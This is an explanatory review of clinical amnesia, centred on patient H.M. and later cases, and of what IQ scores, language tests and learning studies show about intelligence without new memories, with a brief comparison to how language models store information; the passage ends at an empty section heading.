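# What clinical amnesia shows about intelligence and agency without persistent memory

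## What is amnesia, and which claim about intelligence does it test?

Amnesia is a profound loss of memory, usually after brain damage, that may leave a person's other mental abilities largely intact. The best-known case is that of Henry Molaison, an assembly-line worker from Connecticut whom the medical literature called H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes to try to control his severe epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported that half an hour after eating lunch in front of Brenda Milner, the psychologist examining him, H.M. could not name anything he had eaten or remember having eaten at all. He nevertheless seemed relatively normal to a casual observer, according to the paper, because his understanding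 and reasoning had not suffered.

H.M. had apparently lost his memory but kept his intellect, which surprised researchers. Squire (2009) recalls in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* that they had until then thought of memory as spread widely across the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and bound up with perception and intellect. On that view, nobody should be able to lose memory and keep their intellect. His case has since served as evidence on the claim that intelligence requires long-term memory. How strongly it counts against the claim depends on which kind of memory he lost and what intelligence is thought to need memory for.

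### Kinds of memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a person holds and manipulates while attending to it, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Long-term memory is whatever the person keeps after their attention moves on, whether for minutes or for a lifetime. People often call memory of the past hour "short-term", but psychologists class it as long-term. H.M.'s forgotten lunch was therefore a failure of long-term memory.

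How long H.M. could remember something depended less on elapsed time than on attention and capacity. He could hold on to a three-digit number for 15 minutes by rehearsing it continuously, but he forgot the whole episode once his attention shifted. Squire and Wixted (2011), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M*, describe a 1966 experiment that measured his capacity more precisely. The experimenters read out a string of digits, repeated it until the listener could say it back, and then made the next string one digit longer. Healthy people eventually managed strings of 20. H.M. repeated six digits at the first attempt but never managed seven, even after hearing the same seven 25 times. Apparently six digits fitted into his working memory, but learning a seventh would have required him to build up memory from one repetition to the next, which he could not do.

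Researchers still dispute whether working memory always survives amnesia. Some laboratories have found that patients fail after delays of only a few seconds, mostly in tasks that require remembering which object was where. Squire and Wixted respond with the case of G.P., a patient whose damage resembles H.M.'s. He reproduced the positions of one, two or three objects as quickly as healthy people did, but with four objects he failed in all ten attempts. This is the same sudden drop as with the digits, and it suggests that his working memory was overloaded more than damaged.

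Long-term memory has several forms. Declarative memory can be put into words, and it consists of episodic and semantic memory. Episodic memory covers particular events a person took part in, such as a wedding last summer. Semantic memory covers facts and word meanings, without recall of the occasion on which the person learned them. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France, for example, but don't remember when they learned it. Procedural memory consists of learned skills and habits, such as riding a bicycle, which people show by performing them. Squire and Wixted note that skills, unlike declarative memories, are neither true nor false.

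Amnesia affects these forms of memory very unequally. Allen (2018), in the review *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, finds episodic memory consistently impaired and procedural memory intact. Patients may also keep much of the factual knowledge they had before the damage, but researchers disagree about how much patients can add to it.

### Kinds and causes of amnesia

Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form new lasting declarative memories after the damage. H.M.'s family moved to another house on the same street, and ten months later he still had not learned the new address, though he knew the old one perfectly. He read the same magazines again and again without finding them familiar. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories formed before the damage, and H.M. had some of this too. He had forgotten that a favourite uncle had died three years before the operation,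 though his early memories seemed vivid.

Most patients have both kinds, and Allen notes that when one is severe, the other tends to be too. Retrograde loss is usually worst for the period just before the damage, a pattern known as Ribot's law. Film heroes often lose their memory of the past but still learn new things normally, which Thompson (2005), in *Memory*, considers improbable after brain damage.

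The brain needs the hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, to form new episodic memories. On the usual account, the hippocampus and the cortex next to it also support a memory for some time after it forms, while slower changes elsewhere in the cortex build a lasting record. Old knowledge can then survive the loss of the hippocampus because it no longer depends on that structure.

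In his seventies, H.M. could no longer narrate a single event tied to a specific time and place, and some researchers concluded that old personal memories of this kind depend on the hippocampal region for as long as they last. Squire is cautious about this conclusion because brain scans from 2002 and 2003 showed widespread new damage, and memories that H.M. could not refresh may have faded over fifty years.

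H.M.'s case alone does not show what the hippocampus does, because Scoville also removed most of the amygdala and much of the neighbouring cortex. Patient R.B. provides better evidence. He had a lasting but moderate memory impairment after the blood supply to his brain was interrupted in 1978. After his death, examination of the tissue found damage to a single field of the hippocampus on both sides. Damage to the hippocampus is therefore enough to cause amnesia, and damage to neighbouring areas makes the amnesia much worse.

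Surgeons gave up H.M.'s operation once they knew its effects, so later cases mostly have other causes. One is encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. When the herpes simplex virus causes it, it can destroy tissue in the medial temporal lobes, and often beyond them. *Postencephalitic amnesia with long term-working memory impairment* (Baldivia, Saa and colleagues, 2008) describes a 42-year-old man who also had frontal damage, trouble naming things and false memories. Another cause is lack of oxygen, which typically shrinks the hippocampus by about 40 per cent on a scan. Squire and Wixted think this may mean that nearly all its nerve cells are gone.

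Long-term alcohol abuse can cause a severe lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), which can lead to Korsakoff's syndrome. The syndrome mainly damages the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, deep structures connected to the hippocampal region. *Alcohol-Related Thiamine Deficiency* reports that patients may need weeks of practice to learn the way from their room to the cafeteria. It also lists impairments in several other cognitive processes, so when a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome reasons badly, memory loss may not be the cause. Patients whose damage stays close to the hippocampus show the effect of memory loss on intelligence more clearly.

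A small number of people have developmental amnesia, caused by damage to the hippocampus at birth or in childhood. They never had an adult's store of ordinary memories to rely on.

### Reasoning from a dissociation

When brain damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call this a dissociation and take it as evidence that the two are separable. But a single damaged system might also manage an easy task and fail a harder one. For example, a patient who can still read common words but not rare ones is unlikely to have lost a special system for rare words, because rare words are just harder to read.

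A double dissociation, which requires a second patient with the reverse pattern, largely meets this objection. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) pairs H.M. with K.F., a man with a severe head injury who, on hearing two digits, could repeat only the first. Yet K.F. learned and retained new word pairs at a normal rate. The leading theory of the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through the short-term store. The psychologist Tim Shallice remembers telling Elizabeth Warrington, the colleague who had found K.F., that such a patient was impossible on that theory.

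Suppose that one system serves both tasks, and let *r* stand for how much of it a patient has left. More *r* never makes performance on either task worse. If patient A does better than patient B on task I, then A must have the larger *r* and should do at least as well as B on task II. If B does better on task II, no values of *r* fit both results, and the idea of one system with one resource fails. The argument requires comparing the two patients on each task. It is not enough that A does better on task I than on task II while B does the reverse. One task might withstand mild damage and then collapse while the other declines steadily, so two patients with different amounts of damage to the same system could show this pattern.

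Even so, a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate systems. Two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a perfect double dissociation, and nobody infers that separate systems handle the two parts. Chater and Ganis (1991) argue that even when a system does consist of separate parts, the usual reading of such data can be entirely misleading about what those parts are. Davies replies that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, are choosing the best available explanation rather than making a deduction, so a double dissociation can support one theory over another without proving it.

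A single person who is intelligent but cannot form new memories would disprove the claim that intelligence *requires* forming them. We don't also need to find someone who forms new memories but lacks intelligence. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, defend this use of single patients with an example from reading. A theory held that trouble handling the sounds of speech causes trouble reading made-up words. Patient H.B. had severe trouble with speech sounds but read made-up words normally. In their view, one such patient counts against the theory, provided that the result is robust and repeatable and that the patient is not using some unusual strategy to get by.

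Another form of the objection from difficulty is that someone with mild amnesia might have just enough memory left to get through an intelligence test. The strongest counterexamples are therefore the patients with the most severe memory loss, which is one reason H.M. is so important to the argument.

A single case has other limits. Davies explains that to draw conclusions about the normal mind from one damaged brain, researchers assume that the mind has partly independent components, that everyone has the same ones, and that damage removes components without adding new ones. They study single cases because no two injuries are identical, so the average of a group of patients may describe none of them. But the assumptions can fail. Squire and Wixted discuss the possibility that a patient passes a test by using brain structures that healthy people do not use for it. Such a patient would show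 that the task can be done without the hippocampus, but healthy people might still rely on theirs to do it.

### Three readings of the claim

H.M.'s case is consistent with the broadest version of the claim that intelligence requires long-term memory. He spoke English, did arithmetic and knew what a lawn mower was for, all because of long-term memories from before his operation. But he had lost the ability to add to them. Amnesia can therefore help to test whether intelligence needs *new* memories, and people may mean at least three things by that.

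They may mean that a person needs to form new memories to think well now. H.M.'s case directly tests this present-thinking reading. After the operation, he had an above-average IQ, and Scoville and Milner found no deficit in his abstract thinking. Defending this reading requires arguing that the tests missed something, for instance because each problem was short enough to solve before his attention moved on.

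They may mean that a person needs to have formed new memories in order to become intelligent. H.M.'s case doesn't test this claim about development, because his memory had worked normally for most of his first 27 years. The relevant evidence comes from developmental amnesia. Thompson describes three children with early hippocampal damage and very poor episodic memory, all of whom had acquired language, knowledge of the world and schooling. Their cases count against the view that intelligence grows out of remembered episodes, but not against the view that it grows out of stored facts and skills, since they plainly stored a great many. It is hard to see how a child who retained nothing could learn a first word. Comparing these children with adults also requires care, because a young brain may reorganise after an injury, which makes it harder to assume that damage only takes abilities away.

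Or they may mean that a person needs new memories to do work that outlasts a stretch of attention, such as repairing a house or conducting an investigation. H.M. could mow the lawn, but his mother had to tell him where the mower was, even if he had used it the day before. This claim seems the most plausible of the three at the outset, but other people or a notebook can supply some of what the patient forgets. If a patient with good notes could finish the work, then long work would require some kind of record, but not necessarily one in the patient's head.

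The same questions arise for artificial intelligence because of how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, stores information. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and these normally stay fixed in use. During a session, or one continuous run, the model can also draw on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. That text is gone when the session ends, and the model starts the next session exactly as it started the last, unless developers add a store that persists between sessions. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compared this condition with anterograde amnesia and cited the 1957 report on H.M. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still called deployed models "largely static". Many products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now have a store, as *PromptPET* (2026)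 notes, but *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) points out that such stores usually leave the weights unchanged. The usual argument for adding a store is a version of the long-work reading. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps, cannot reuse what worked last time if it keeps no record, and it repeats its mistakes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

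## How well do people with amnesia do on tests of intelligence?

Scoville and Milner gave intelligence tests to H.M. and to other patients who had had similar operations. Six of the seven who finished scored average or above. These scores suggest that people who cannot form new memories can still think well.

### The ten cases of 1957

Scoville had first used the operation he performed on H.M. to treat psychosis. Over seven years his group had performed about 300 partial lobotomies, mostly on people with severe schizophrenia, and in 30 of the worst cases they also removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes. This did little for the psychosis, but Scoville noticed that these patients rarely had seizures afterwards. H.M. had epilepsy and no psychosis, and Scoville hoped the same removal would reduce H.M.'s seizures. The paper calls H.M.'s operation "frankly experimental".

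H.M.'s memory loss was obvious at once. M.B., a psychiatric patient with an equally large removal, had also lost her memory, but her disturbed state had hidden the loss. Milner then examined all ten patients in the series who were well enough to cooperate. Nine had had tissue removed from both sides of the brain, and the tenth, E.G., only from the right, in an emergency operation to relieve swelling.

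The patients took two tests. The Wechsler-Bellevue Intelligence Scale is a set of short tests of such things as vocabulary, arithmetic and picture puzzles, and it gives an IQ. The Wechsler Memory Scale asks people to repeat stories, reproduce drawings and learn pairs of words, and it gives a "memory quotient". Both scales put the average at 100, and a healthy person's two scores should lie close together. Three patients were too ill or restless to finish. The others scored as follows, with the length of the removal as the surgeon estimated it:

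| Patient | Removal | IQ | Memory quotient | Gap | Memory loss on examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | both sides, 8 cm | 112 | 67 | 45 | severe |
| D.C. | both sides, 5.5 cm | 122 | 70 | 52 | severe |
| M.B. | both sides, 8 cm | 78 | 60 | 18 | severe |
| A.Z. | both sides, 5 cm | 96 | 84 | 12 | moderate |
| M.R. | both sides, 5 cm | 123 | 81 | 42 | moderate |
| I.S. | both sides, 4 cm, hippocampus spared | 122 | 125 | −3 | none |
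| E.G. | right side only, 9 cm | 93 | 90 | 3 | none |

On scales of this kind, about two-thirds of people score within 15 points, or one standard deviation, of the average. An IQ of 112 is higher than that of about four in five people, while only one or two in a hundred score as low as 67. The 45-point gap between H.M.'s two scores is three standard deviations, and D.C.'s gap of 52 points is about three and a half. D.C., a doctor, still scored in the test's superior range for intelligence, but half an hour after drawing a dog and an elephant at Milner's request, he did not recognise the drawings as his own.

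The last two patients in the table help rule out other explanations for the gap. I.S. had lived with schizophrenia for 20 years, received intensive electroshock treatment, and suffered accidental brainstem damage during surgery, but she kept her hippocampus, and her memory was as good as her intellect. E.G. lost the hippocampus on only one side, and her memory recovered after a few weeks.

Scoville and Milner's paper gives an IQ from before the operation only for H.M. He scored 104 in August 1953 and 112 twenty months after surgery, with a particularly large gain in arithmetic. Scoville and Milner thought he might have been less drowsy the second time. It is very unlikely that he improved by remembering the questions. His scores on four Wechsler subtests, including vocabulary and general information, showed no significant change between 1953 and 2000.

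M.B.'s IQ of 78 is the only result that might suggest harm to the intellect. However, an earlier examiner had found her verbal intelligence normal, and Milner found her vocabulary, attention span and comprehension normal too. Without a score from before the operation, nobody can tell whether her IQ had fallen or had been low throughout her illness.

The gap between IQ and memory score is a poor guide to how severe a patient's amnesia is. M.R.'s gap was nearly as large as H.M.'s, but she knew what year it was and remembered having had an operation in 1952. M.B., whose memory was as bad as H.M.'s, had a gap of only 18 points because her IQ was low to begin with. The scores show that memory can be impaired when intellect is not, but Milner needed interviews to establish how much memory each patient had left.

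### Later patients

The patients of 1957 had large removals of brain tissue, and most of them also had a psychiatric illness. Later researchers found people with smaller injuries and no such history. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* (Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues, 2007) reports on four men whose brain scans showed damage to the hippocampus on both sides but none in the neighbouring parts of the temporal lobe. Their verbal IQs ranged from 99 to 116 and averaged 109.5, compared with an average of 107.7 for six healthy men of similar age and education. The patient with the highest IQ had been studying for a PhD when inflammation damaged his hippocampus. He had to give up the degree because of his memory, but he still tested as normal on language, planning and control of attention.

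K.A., a Frenchman with developmental amnesia, lost more than half the volume of his hippocampus to a lack of oxygen at birth. Jonin, Calia and colleagues (2019), in *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding*, report that he had an IQ of 97 and a memory quotient of 53. He did better than 63 per cent of people on a test of reasoning about visual patterns, but he was in the lowest 0.1 per cent for recalling a story after a delay. Unlike H.M., he has no IQ score from before his injury for comparison, because he was injured at birth. His case shows that a person can reach an average IQ without ever having had a normal memory for events.

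Memory quotients may understate memory loss, because parts of the memory scale test attention more than memory. K.A. did better than 95 per cent of people on one of these parts, called mental control.

These averages do not show how often amnesia spares the intellect, because researchers who want to study memory loss choose patients who have little else wrong with them. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, recalls that his colleague Elizabeth Warrington had carefully selected the amnesic patients they studied together on this basis. Such studies rarely include people who have lost both memory and intellect, as many with Alzheimer's disease have. This selection does not weaken the argument from single exceptions, but we can infer little about amnesic people in general from an average IQ of 109.5.

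### How the scores are possible

A person taking an intelligence test rarely has to remember anything for long. In the arithmetic subtest, the examiner reads out a problem and the person solves it in their head within a time limit. In another subtest, they hear a jumble of letters and numbers and must sort them into numerical and alphabetical order. Visual puzzles usually stay in view until the person has answered. No question requires remembering the previous one, so working memory is enough for each.

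H.M., D.C. and M.B. could all keep a three-figure number or a pair of unrelated words in mind for several minutes, until something distracted them. Once H.M. had started a new test, he could not recall what the last one had been about, and he did not recognise it if Milner gave it again, but this did not lower his IQ. He had more trouble retaining material that he could not easily rehearse in words. Squire notes that he forgot faces and designs in less than a minute.

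Scoville and Milner wrote that these patients forgot "the instant" their attention shifted, which probably exaggerates the speed. Baddeley had heard the same claim from Warrington and doubted it, because healthy people's short-term memories fade over about 20 seconds. He and Warrington tested a patient with dense amnesia and found that she forgot at the normal rate. They then found broadly the same result across Warrington's group of patients.

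Some patients can hold far more than a few digits in mind. In *Prose recall and amnesia*, Baddeley and Wilson (2002) described two highly intelligent people with dense amnesia who could repeat a story well immediately after hearing it but could recall almost nothing after a delay. According to Baddeley's later account, they scored 12 and 9.5 on immediate recall of a short story, which he counts as good performance, but zero on both delayed recall and a test of everyday memory. Such a story typically contains 15 to 20 separate ideas, whereas most people start to make mistakes after five or six unrelated words.

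Baddeley's own theory could not easily explain this result. In 1974, he and Graham Hitch had proposed that working memory consists of a central executive, which controls attention, and two small temporary stores, one for speech sounds and one for visual and spatial information. The central executive stored nothing, and neither store was large enough for a whole story. One possible explanation was that the patients kept the story in mind by temporarily activating what they already knew. In *The episodic buffer* (2000), Baddeley objected that reactivating old knowledge does not explain how people build something new from it. He pointed out that few people have thought about an elephant that plays ice hockey, but anyone who knows about elephants and hockey can work out how it might hold the stick and whether it should play in goal. He proposed a fourth component, the episodic buffer, which briefly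 holds information from the senses and long-term memory and combines it into a single scene or episode.

Baddeley also passed on an observation by the psychologist Endel Tulving. A densely amnesic patient said he could still play a good game of bridge, so Tulving watched him play. The patient kept track of the contract and which cards had been played, and he and his partner won. This is only one informal observation, and the man evidently already knew the game well. Still, a hand of bridge takes much longer than most questions on an intelligence test and requires a player to keep updating what he knows.

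In a wider sample of people with memory problems, Baddeley and Wilson found that the amnesic patients who could repeat a story immediately after hearing it were those who had kept their intelligence and their executive abilities, meaning the control of attention and planning. Patients with Alzheimer's disease typically did badly both immediately and after a delay. But Gooding, Isaac and Mayes (2005), in a paper also titled *Prose recall and amnesia*, reported that their own amnesic patients did not fit this account well.

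Several of the patients described above do not fit this explanation easily either. H.M. and D.C. had high IQs but poor immediate recall of stories, while A.Z., with an IQ of 96, had normal recall. D.C.'s poor recall might be explained by the cuts Scoville also made beneath his frontal lobes, which are important for executive control. K.A.'s is harder to explain, because he had an average IQ and did normally on several tests of executive ability, yet his immediate recall of stories was in the lowest 0.1 per cent. Good immediate recall in amnesia may therefore require preserved intelligence, but an average IQ does not seem to guarantee good recall or depend on it.

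Patients also draw on what they learned before their injury. Like healthy people, they remember sentences better than random lists of words, and Allen notes that they also remember digits better when the digits are shown in a familiar keypad layout. IQ tests include word meanings and arithmetic that people learned long ago, so H.M.'s IQ score of 112 partly reflects old knowledge as well as working memory. The score is still strong evidence that he could solve short problems without forming new lasting memories. It is harder to judge from the score whether he could have composed something longer or more original, and researchers have disagreed about this.

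### Was H.M.'s language impaired?

In *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II*, MacKay, Johnson and Hadley (2013) argue that H.M. had a language problem that his IQ did not reveal. They compared him with eight healthy people of similar age, education, type of work and IQ. On each trial, participants saw a picture with two or three words printed below it and had to describe the picture in one grammatical sentence using those words. One of H.M.'s answers was "Before at first you cross across."

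H.M. made ordinary slips, such as saying the wrong preposition and then correcting it, no more often than the healthy people he was compared with. But he made more errors in putting words together, and he left them uncorrected. For instance, he might refer to a man as "her", though he never gave a man a woman's name. He also produced 14 words or phrases that came from free association and did not fit what he was describing, while the healthy people produced none.

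MacKay and colleagues think that the hippocampal region helps people combine familiar units into new phrases and sentences, much as it helps them combine the parts of a new event into a memory. H.M. could still retrieve words and stock phrases, so he relied on them. If this is right, the damage that stopped him from forming new memories also made it harder to express new thoughts, and the claim is partly true when read as being about thinking in the present. The argument is more serious because H.M. matched the comparison group on IQ, yet they were clearly better at making up sentences.

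H.M.'s fluent small talk could have hidden his trouble with language. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* (2013) quotes his attempt to explain why a lay teacher rather than a nun had taken over a class at his school. The answer has so many unfinished and uncorrected phrases that readers have to reconstruct its meaning. However, H.M. was about 72 when he took the sentence test in 1998, and the judges who marked the free associations knew which answers were his.

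The main objection is that other patients with similar or worse damage do not talk like this. In *Semantic knowledge in patient H.M. and other patients* (Schmolck, Kensinger and colleagues, 2002), H.M. made many grammatical errors when asked to define objects. Three patients with more extensive temporal lobe damage made no more errors than healthy people, so the researchers concluded that his temporal lobe injury was an unlikely cause. Two patients with damage only to the hippocampus performed much like healthy people across 13 tests of semantic memory. H.M. may have spoken this way before his operation because of his schooling and background, although MacKay and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing him with people who had similar histories.

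Damage elsewhere in H.M.'s brain is another possible cause. Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014), in *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning*, found a small injury in the left frontal lobe, just above the eye socket, and widespread abnormalities in the white matter, the tissue that connects different parts of the brain. MacKay and colleagues had argued that the changes visible on his later scans almost certainly developed after they tested him. This argument applies to the frontal injury only if that also developed after the tests.

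The examination also found a significant amount of hippocampal tissue still in place. Squire recounts that scans in the 1990s had already shown that the removal extended a little over 5 centimetres from the tip of the temporal lobe, not 8. H.M. is therefore a less clear example of a person without a hippocampus than researchers once assumed. However, the remaining tissue may have been of little use to him. A Columbia University researcher who commented on Annese and colleagues pointed out that the surgery had destroyed nearly all of the entorhinal cortex, which supplies one part of the hippocampus with almost all its input. The claim about intelligence depends more on the state of his memory, which was very poor, than on how much tissue remained.

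The evidence from other patients is good evidence against blaming H.M.'s grammar on his amnesia, but it doesn't show that amnesia leaves language untouched. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* (2014) describes experiments in which people looked at a scene while listening to a short dialogue about two characters. Healthy people quickly worked out whom a pronoun such as "she" referred to, but patients with hippocampal amnesia had trouble keeping track of such references even within a sentence or two. H.M. also had trouble with pronouns. The common difficulty might be in keeping track of how things relate to each other, a possibility that has led to a second dispute.

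### Relations held for a few seconds

Most tests that show intact working memory in amnesia use single items, such as digits, tones or one position on a screen. Some researchers believe that the hippocampus is needed for remembering relations between items, however short the delay. In one of their early experiments, amnesic patients often failed to notice that an object in a scene had moved since they last saw it. Other researchers replicated this result but objected that around 14 seconds passed before the question about the object, and that patients might have been trying to remember several scenes at once. When they showed one scene at a time, the patients did about as well as healthy people after 3 seconds and worse only after 14.

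*Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* (Yee, Hannula and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments designed to answer this objection. The five patients had IQs between 84 and 102, all at least 25 points above their memory scores. They generally scored within normal limits on standard working-memory tests. In each trial the patients studied a scene, such as a beach, waited 4 seconds, and then saw either the same scene or a version with one object moved. They said whether anything had changed and which object had moved, guessing if necessary. The same objects appeared in trial after trial in different arrangements, so remembering which objects were there did not help.

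With eight movable objects, the patients judged 55 per cent of the scenes correctly and healthy people 67 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This version may have been too hard for anyone's working memory. The second version used four objects and briefly highlighted them so that nobody could overlook them. Healthy people judged 94 per cent of these scenes correctly and the patients 68 per cent. When patients correctly said that something had changed, they picked the right object from the four 52 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for healthy people. A patient with damage only to the hippocampus did no better than those with wider damage.

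Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of working memory. Yee and colleagues argue that four objects are within its normal capacity, and that the hippocampus matters whenever people must remember relations, regardless of the delay. Their critics, including Squire, attribute such failures to overloaded working memory, as Squire and Wixted did with G.P.'s sudden failure at four objects. On that view, healthy people complete such tasks with help from long-term memory, even when the delay is only a few seconds, and patients cannot. Four objects, each with its own place in a detailed scene, could easily amount to more than four things to remember, so the same data can support both accounts.

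Single cases give conflicting evidence on the relational account. As the account predicts, K.A. could briefly remember coloured shapes, where the colour is part of the object, but not which colour went with which shape when the two appeared separately. But Jon, another man with developmental amnesia, did well on a very similar task. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* (2024) reports that when colour and shape were in different places, he scored as much as one standard deviation above the average of a younger healthy group.

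This might be because K.A.'s damage extends beyond the hippocampus to several connected structures, including parts of the thalamus, whereas Jon's appears confined to the hippocampus. The length of the delay may also matter. *Intact high-resolution working memory binding in a patient with developmental amnesia* (2022) found Jon's memory for such combinations normal and precise after 1 second, and notes that other studies have tended to find clearer deficits from 4 or 5 seconds onwards. Earlier tests found no deficit in Jon at delays of up to 10 seconds, but they might have missed a loss of precision. He did show a deficit on a surprise test several minutes later.

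Patients with amnesia can usually hold in mind a few items they can rehearse, but they may have trouble holding new arrangements of items for several seconds, so the evidence so far doesn't support saying that amnesia always leaves working memory intact. A person who has trouble with arrangements could still get a normal IQ, because the visual puzzles in an intelligence test, though full of relations, stay in view while the person thinks. In Yee and colleagues' experiment, the beach scene disappeared for 4 seconds, which was enough for the patients to do worse than healthy people.

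## What can people with amnesia still learn?

People with amnesia can lose track of an object in a scene within seconds, but they can retain some of what they learn for months or years. They pick up skills and habits, and many also learn facts with enough repetition. Even the most severely affected patients keep some long-term memory, which limits what their cases can prove about intelligence.

### Skills and habits

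Milner's mirror-drawing task gave the first clear evidence of preserved learning. The person traces the outline of a star but can see the star and their own hand only in a mirror. At first, most people keep moving their hand the wrong way at the corners. H.M. improved over three days of practice, although he did not remember having done the task before. According to *Learning to remember*, researchers did not fully appreciate the implications at the time because they thought of motor memory as a special, less cognitive kind of memory. They later found that amnesic patients could also learn many perceptual and cognitive skills. A patient taking an intelligence test might therefore get quicker at a type of puzzle without remembering having seen one before.

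Patients can also learn choices by habit, though slowly. In one task, the examiner puts out two objects, and the person picks one and finds out whether it was correct. The same eight pairs keep coming up, and the correct object in each pair never changes. Healthy people memorise the answers quickly. In the 1990s, H.M. and other amnesic patients learned little or nothing on a task of this kind, and the researchers concluded that people cannot learn it by habit. But E.P. and G.P., two patients with large temporal lobe injuries, gradually learned the eight pairs over many weeks of practice. At the start of each session, neither man could describe the task, the instructions or the objects. Their performance collapsed when the examiners instead asked them to sort all 16 objects into correct and incorrect ones. Someone who knew which objects were correct could have done this easily, so the two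 men had apparently learned only how to respond to the pairs.

It is less clear whether people with amnesia can still learn sequences unconsciously. In the usual test, a target keeps appearing at one of four positions on a screen, and the person presses the matching key as fast as possible. The positions follow a repeating order that nobody mentions. People who have learned the order respond faster to it than to a new one. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* (Miller, Kennard and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results for amnesia. Patients learned simple orders, in which each position predicts the next. In harder orders, only the last two positions together predict the next. Patients learned these in some experiments but did worse than healthy people in another.

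Miller and colleagues then tested nine men with damage to only one field of the hippocampus. The men watched sequences of the harder kind without pressing any keys. Afterwards they could recognise a sequence that had moved between four positions, but they did no better than chance with one that had stayed in a single place. Whether people with amnesia can learn a sequence seems to depend on details of the task, and no theory yet explains this well.

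### Teaching facts to adults

Amnesic adults have much more trouble learning facts than skills. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to teach H.M. eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy people learned the meanings in 7.3 trials on average. H.M. had learned none of them when the experimenters stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated that he would have needed 335.

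Other patients tried to learn 40 three-word sentences, such as "medicine cured hiccup", well enough to supply the last word. Their score rose from zero to 19 per cent, while healthy people got more than 75 per cent. E.P. learned none. He did learn such sentences in a later experiment with at least 32 sessions (O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin, 2004, *Evidence for Semantic Learning in Profound Amnesia*), but he still scored well below healthy people who had two sessions. He could not complete a sentence if the experimenters replaced one of its words with a synonym, and he was no more confident when he was right than when he was wrong. He seems to have learned the sentences the same way he learned the pairs of objects, as responses to a particular prompt.

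In the 1980s, the psychologists Elizabeth Glisky, Daniel Schacter and Endel Tulving taught computer terms to four patients with memory disorders. Each patient saw a definition, such as "to store a program on a disk", and the first letter of the term, S for SAVE. More letters appeared one at a time until the patient guessed the word. On later trials, the researchers removed the letters one by one until the patient could give the term from the definition alone. The patients learned about 15 terms and still knew them six weeks later. In later experiments with the same method, even severely amnesic patients learned to write and edit simple programs, save them to disk and retrieve them.

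The method keeps patients from making many wrong guesses, which might interfere with their memory of the right answer. Patients could also build on what they already knew, since terms such as "save" and "loop" are ordinary words. Even so, Duff and colleagues conclude that patients taught by this and similar methods learn far more slowly than healthy people and retain only a fraction as much. What they learn is also often rigid unless the training is varied. A patient might recall the term for a definition they had practised but fail to recall it when someone phrased the definition differently.

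In one experiment, however, four amnesic adults learned as fast as healthy people. Each sat across a low barrier from a spouse or friend and described 12 abstract figures so that the partner could put a matching set of cards in the same order. The patients invented names for the figures, such as "siesta man" for one resembling a person lying against a tree, and over repeated rounds they needed less time and fewer words. They retained the names half an hour and six months later, and one patient retained them for two years. But when the partners invented the names, the patients learned little. Duff, who led the experiment, and her colleagues think this is because the names patients invented drew on what the figures already reminded them of, while a name invented by a partner was an arbitrary new link. Much of what people learn is arbitrary in this way, including most words of a language.

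### What H.M. learned in fifty years

H.M. failed to learn the eight rare words in the laboratory, but he learned a little from decades of television, magazines and conversation. In 2002, when he was 76, O'Kane and colleagues read him first names and asked for whatever last name came to mind. The list included 35 people they classed as becoming famous after his operation. He gave the famous last name for 12 of them, including Elvis Presley and Ray Charles. He might have relied on word association alone, without knowing who they were, so the next day the experimenters described each person before giving the first name. This time he got 23 of the 35. For people famous before his operation, the descriptions raised his score from 18 to 33 out of 35. The descriptions helped about as much with the newer names as with the older ones, which suggests that he had connected the newer names with facts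 about the people.

The researchers then paired famous names with names from a Boston telephone book. H.M. picked out 88 per cent of the people who had become famous after his operation. Healthy people of his age picked out 94 per cent, but the difference was not statistically reliable. He gave half as much correct information as the healthy people did about why these people were famous, but almost as much about people who were famous before his operation. He knew that Lee Harvey Oswald had "assassinated the president", but he described Yoko Ono as "an important man in Japan". He said in this session that John F. Kennedy had been assassinated, though on earlier occasions he had said that Kennedy was still alive.

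These scores may overstate how much H.M. had learned. The names in the first test belonged to people whose faces he had previously picked out as famous, so they were not a fair sample of celebrities. Some of the people classed as newly famous, such as Picasso and Gandhi, were also well known before 1953. But fame before 1953 cannot explain what he knew about Oswald, or about John Glenn, the astronaut he called "the first rocketeer", who first orbited the Earth in 1962.

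H.M. knew more about celebrities of the 1960s than those of the 1980s, whereas healthy people know most about recent ones. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that he could learn a fact only after encountering it many times, and he had had more years to encounter the older names. They found no sign in half a century of testing that he had remembered a single new event. He seems to have learned that Kennedy was shot without remembering ever hearing it.

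H.M.'s knowledge was also more flexible than E.P.'s. He could identify some famous people from both their names and their photographs, and from differently worded questions. O'Kane and colleagues suggest this might be because he had kept some of the cortex next to the hippocampus that E.P. had lost. But E.P. had practised fixed sentences in a laboratory, while H.M. had come across famous people in many settings over many years, so the difference might come from how they learned.

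### Growing up with amnesia

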